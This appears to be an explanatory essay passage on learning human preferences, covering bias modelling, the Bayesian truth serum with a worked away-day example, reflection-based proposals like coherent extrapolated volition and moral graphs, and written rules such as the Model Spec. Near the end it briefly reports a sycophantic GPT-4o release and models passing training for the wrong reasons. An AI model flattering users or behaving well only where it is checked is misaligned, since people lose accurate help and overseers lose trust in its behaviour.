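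A biased person's behaviour can even reveal more about her preferences than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her route doesn't show which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more. The learner can infer her preference from this only if it has the right model of her optimism.

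People also get better at what they do, so a bias the learner finds may later disappear. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies someone whose choices start out poor and improve with experience. It proves that some methods can recover her reward function under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### Making honesty worthwhile

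Someone who hides a want knows the answer, so a surveyor needs to make the truth safe or profitable to tell. List experiments make it safer but reveal only a percentage for the group. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which pays each respondent. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Each answer then earns

score = ln(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

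where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second payment rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to make them carefully.

Suppose a firm asks its staff whether they enjoy the annual away day. They all believe that either 60 per cent or 20 per cent of staff dislike it, and that both are equally likely. Someone who dislikes it treats her own feeling as evidence. By Bayes' rule, she thinks the higher figure is 75 per cent likely, and she expects 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent of staff to agree with her. A colleague who enjoys the day expects only 33 per cent to dislike it. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

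| Answer | If 60% dislike it | If 20% dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| "I dislike it" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| "I enjoy it" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

She expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, if she tells the truth, and about −0.19 if she lies. Her colleague expects 0.05 for the truth and −0.28 for a lie. Both do better by telling the truth because people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do, so their own answer is the one they expect to be more common than predicted.

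At £1 a point, a respondent earns about 30p more by telling the truth than by lying. That won't be enough to keep her honest if she thinks her manager might see her answer. The scheme also assumes that there are many respondents, that they share the same starting beliefs, and that each expects the others to be honest.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method mainly by asking people which items on a list they recognised. Some of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch false claims. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. This is good evidence that the payments reduce boasting, but less direct evidence about how people report embarrassing tastes, which a surveyor can't check.

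The scheme rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. If the shoppers who picked the rightmost stockings had all praised the finer knit, and few had predicted that others would, the scheme would have paid them well for giving a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Someone with no opinion of the away day can't report one, however much the firm offers. Median aggregation and charges for influence share this limit, because they too assume that people know their preferences.

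Learners that choose each question based on earlier answers give people another reason to lie. Suppose a learner offers someone £5 or a gamble, and raises the certain sum to £8 if she takes the gamble. If it pays out only her last choice, she should take the gamble first even if she prefers the £5, because she can then choose the £8. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) studies how many questions a learner needs if it must keep truthful answers worthwhile throughout.

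### Learning from reflection

People who don't know what they want may need time and information more than money. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want after ideal reflection. According to LessWrong's article of the same name, the AI would predict what we would choose "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we hope to be. It would do this repeatedly for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

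People may not all reach the same conclusions after reflection. Yudkowsky has explained that the AI should act only where their reflective wishes largely agree, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Suppose that, after reflection, nearly everyone wants to end malaria but people remain divided over how much land to leave wild. The AI would fight malaria and avoid settling the question of land. It can't always leave a question open, though. If people disagree about whether to save an endangered species, the species will go extinct if the AI waits long enough.

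Nobody knows how to carry out the proposal. According to an older version of the article on LessWrong, Yudkowsky thought that writing it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The prediction would depend on a model of humans, since nobody has observed how people behave after ideal reflection. Errors in that model could affect the result, as they do in ordinary value learning.

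Paul Christiano has proposed a more modest remedy, an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action a person would rate highest if she considered it at length. The woman who kept putting off her paper would, on reflection, reject an assistant's plan to take it off her calendar. The assistant needs only a good prediction of her considered judgement, not a formula for her procrastination. But her judgement is only as good as her understanding of the action, and a complicated plan may have effects she doesn't see. Christiano proposes giving her AI assistants to help her examine the plan, which works only if she can trust what they tell her.

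*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that people have tried. A chatbot asks participants how an AI should respond in some situation and what they think matters there. It turns each person's answer into a "values card", a short description of what to pay attention to. Participants then compare cards and say whether one is wiser than another for that situation. These judgements form a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation, a card and a wiser card.

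For example, one card for advising a teenager who wants to leave school might be to uphold her parents' wishes, and another might be to help her find out what she would miss. If most people judge the second card wiser, a developer has a reason to prefer it even if more people started with the first. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with 500 Americans on three divisive topics, including advice about abortion. About 89 per cent felt well represented by it, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair. These figures show that people who disagree can accept the procedure, but not that the cards at the top are wiser or that participants would choose them again a month later.

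The chatbot that helps people reflect can also influence them, because it writes the card that the participant approves. Labellers in Wu's experiment rarely objected to swapped answers, so some participants might accept a card that doesn't quite express their view. If the chatbot describes one value more fluently than another, it could steer many people in the same direction without anyone intending it.

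A small push can have a large effect if reflection reinforces itself. Suppose someone gives liberty 55 per cent of the weight and security 45 per cent, and mostly reads arguments for the side she already favours. If each round of reading squares the ratio between the two weights, liberty has more than 99 per cent after five rounds. If she had started with 45 per cent on liberty, it would have ended with less than 1 per cent. Either result would follow from her own reflection, and she might endorse it. This example exaggerates how far most people move, but it shows why a developer should test whether different starting points and different questions lead to the same conclusion.

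Reflection does little about concealment, since people can reflect honestly and then lie about what they concluded. It may weaken some bad goals, such as a wish for revenge that fades when someone learns the facts, but other malice may survive. Looking for desires that converge after reflection would exclude one person's grudge, but not a prejudice that nearly everyone kept.

### Writing the principles down

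Developers can also rely less on behaviour by writing down how a system should act. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

The Model Spec relies on a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that people can change. By contrast, Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it gives its reasons and intentions at length because it thinks this makes good values more likely to develop in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to produce training data and rank answers.

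Written principles can correct for desires that are a poor guide to what is good. The Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy, however much users enjoy it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also points to a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. Neither rule requires anyone to infer from a click whether a user's craving reflects their values.

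But the writers still have to decide which wants to overrule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer starts on the plan, and the disapproved one first raises ethical questions. OpenAI says it doesn't want a model to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. A model could follow this example without pushing cigarettes on Bob the smoker, who hasn't asked for any.

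Models also have to learn a written rule in training. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, for several reasons. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something that conflicts with it, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests meant to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI believes the results show real improvement over time, although part of the measured improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

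The people who write down a model's goals may be unclear about those goals themselves. OpenAI admits that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgements. It reports that staff often reach agreement when they write the trade-offs down precisely, which suggests that drafting helps people work out what they want. Where the writers remain vague, the model has to infer their goals from statements that may be as incomplete as the answer "money" in Armstrong's example.

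People who write an AI's rules may also serve their own interests. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which could mean keeping the public's trust or avoiding trouble for the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that whoever controls the top level of the chain of command can change the other rules. A commenter on the LessWrong copy worried that a company could publish one document and give its internal models another that favours its shareholders.

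Publication is a partial safeguard because outsiders can compare a model with the published rules. OpenAI says that it has changed many of its rules after public feedback, but its own staff still approve the final text. *Claude's Constitution*, from Anthropic, lists Askell and Carlsmith as its main authors and several Claude models as contributors. Earlier models may therefore pass on some of what they learned in training to the document that shapes later ones.

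| Remedy | Unclear goals | Hidden goals | Bad goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer biases and goals together | Helps if the learner can model the bias | Helps only if the learner also sees unguarded behaviour | Can separate temptation from lasting wants |
| Reward honest answers | No help | Helps if the reward outweighs the reason to hide | No help |
| Learn from reflection | Helps, but the result may depend on the starting point | Little help | Helps if the goal fades on reflection |
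| Write principles down | Little help with what a particular user wants | Avoids relying on users' answers for general rules | Helps as far as the authors' judgement is good |
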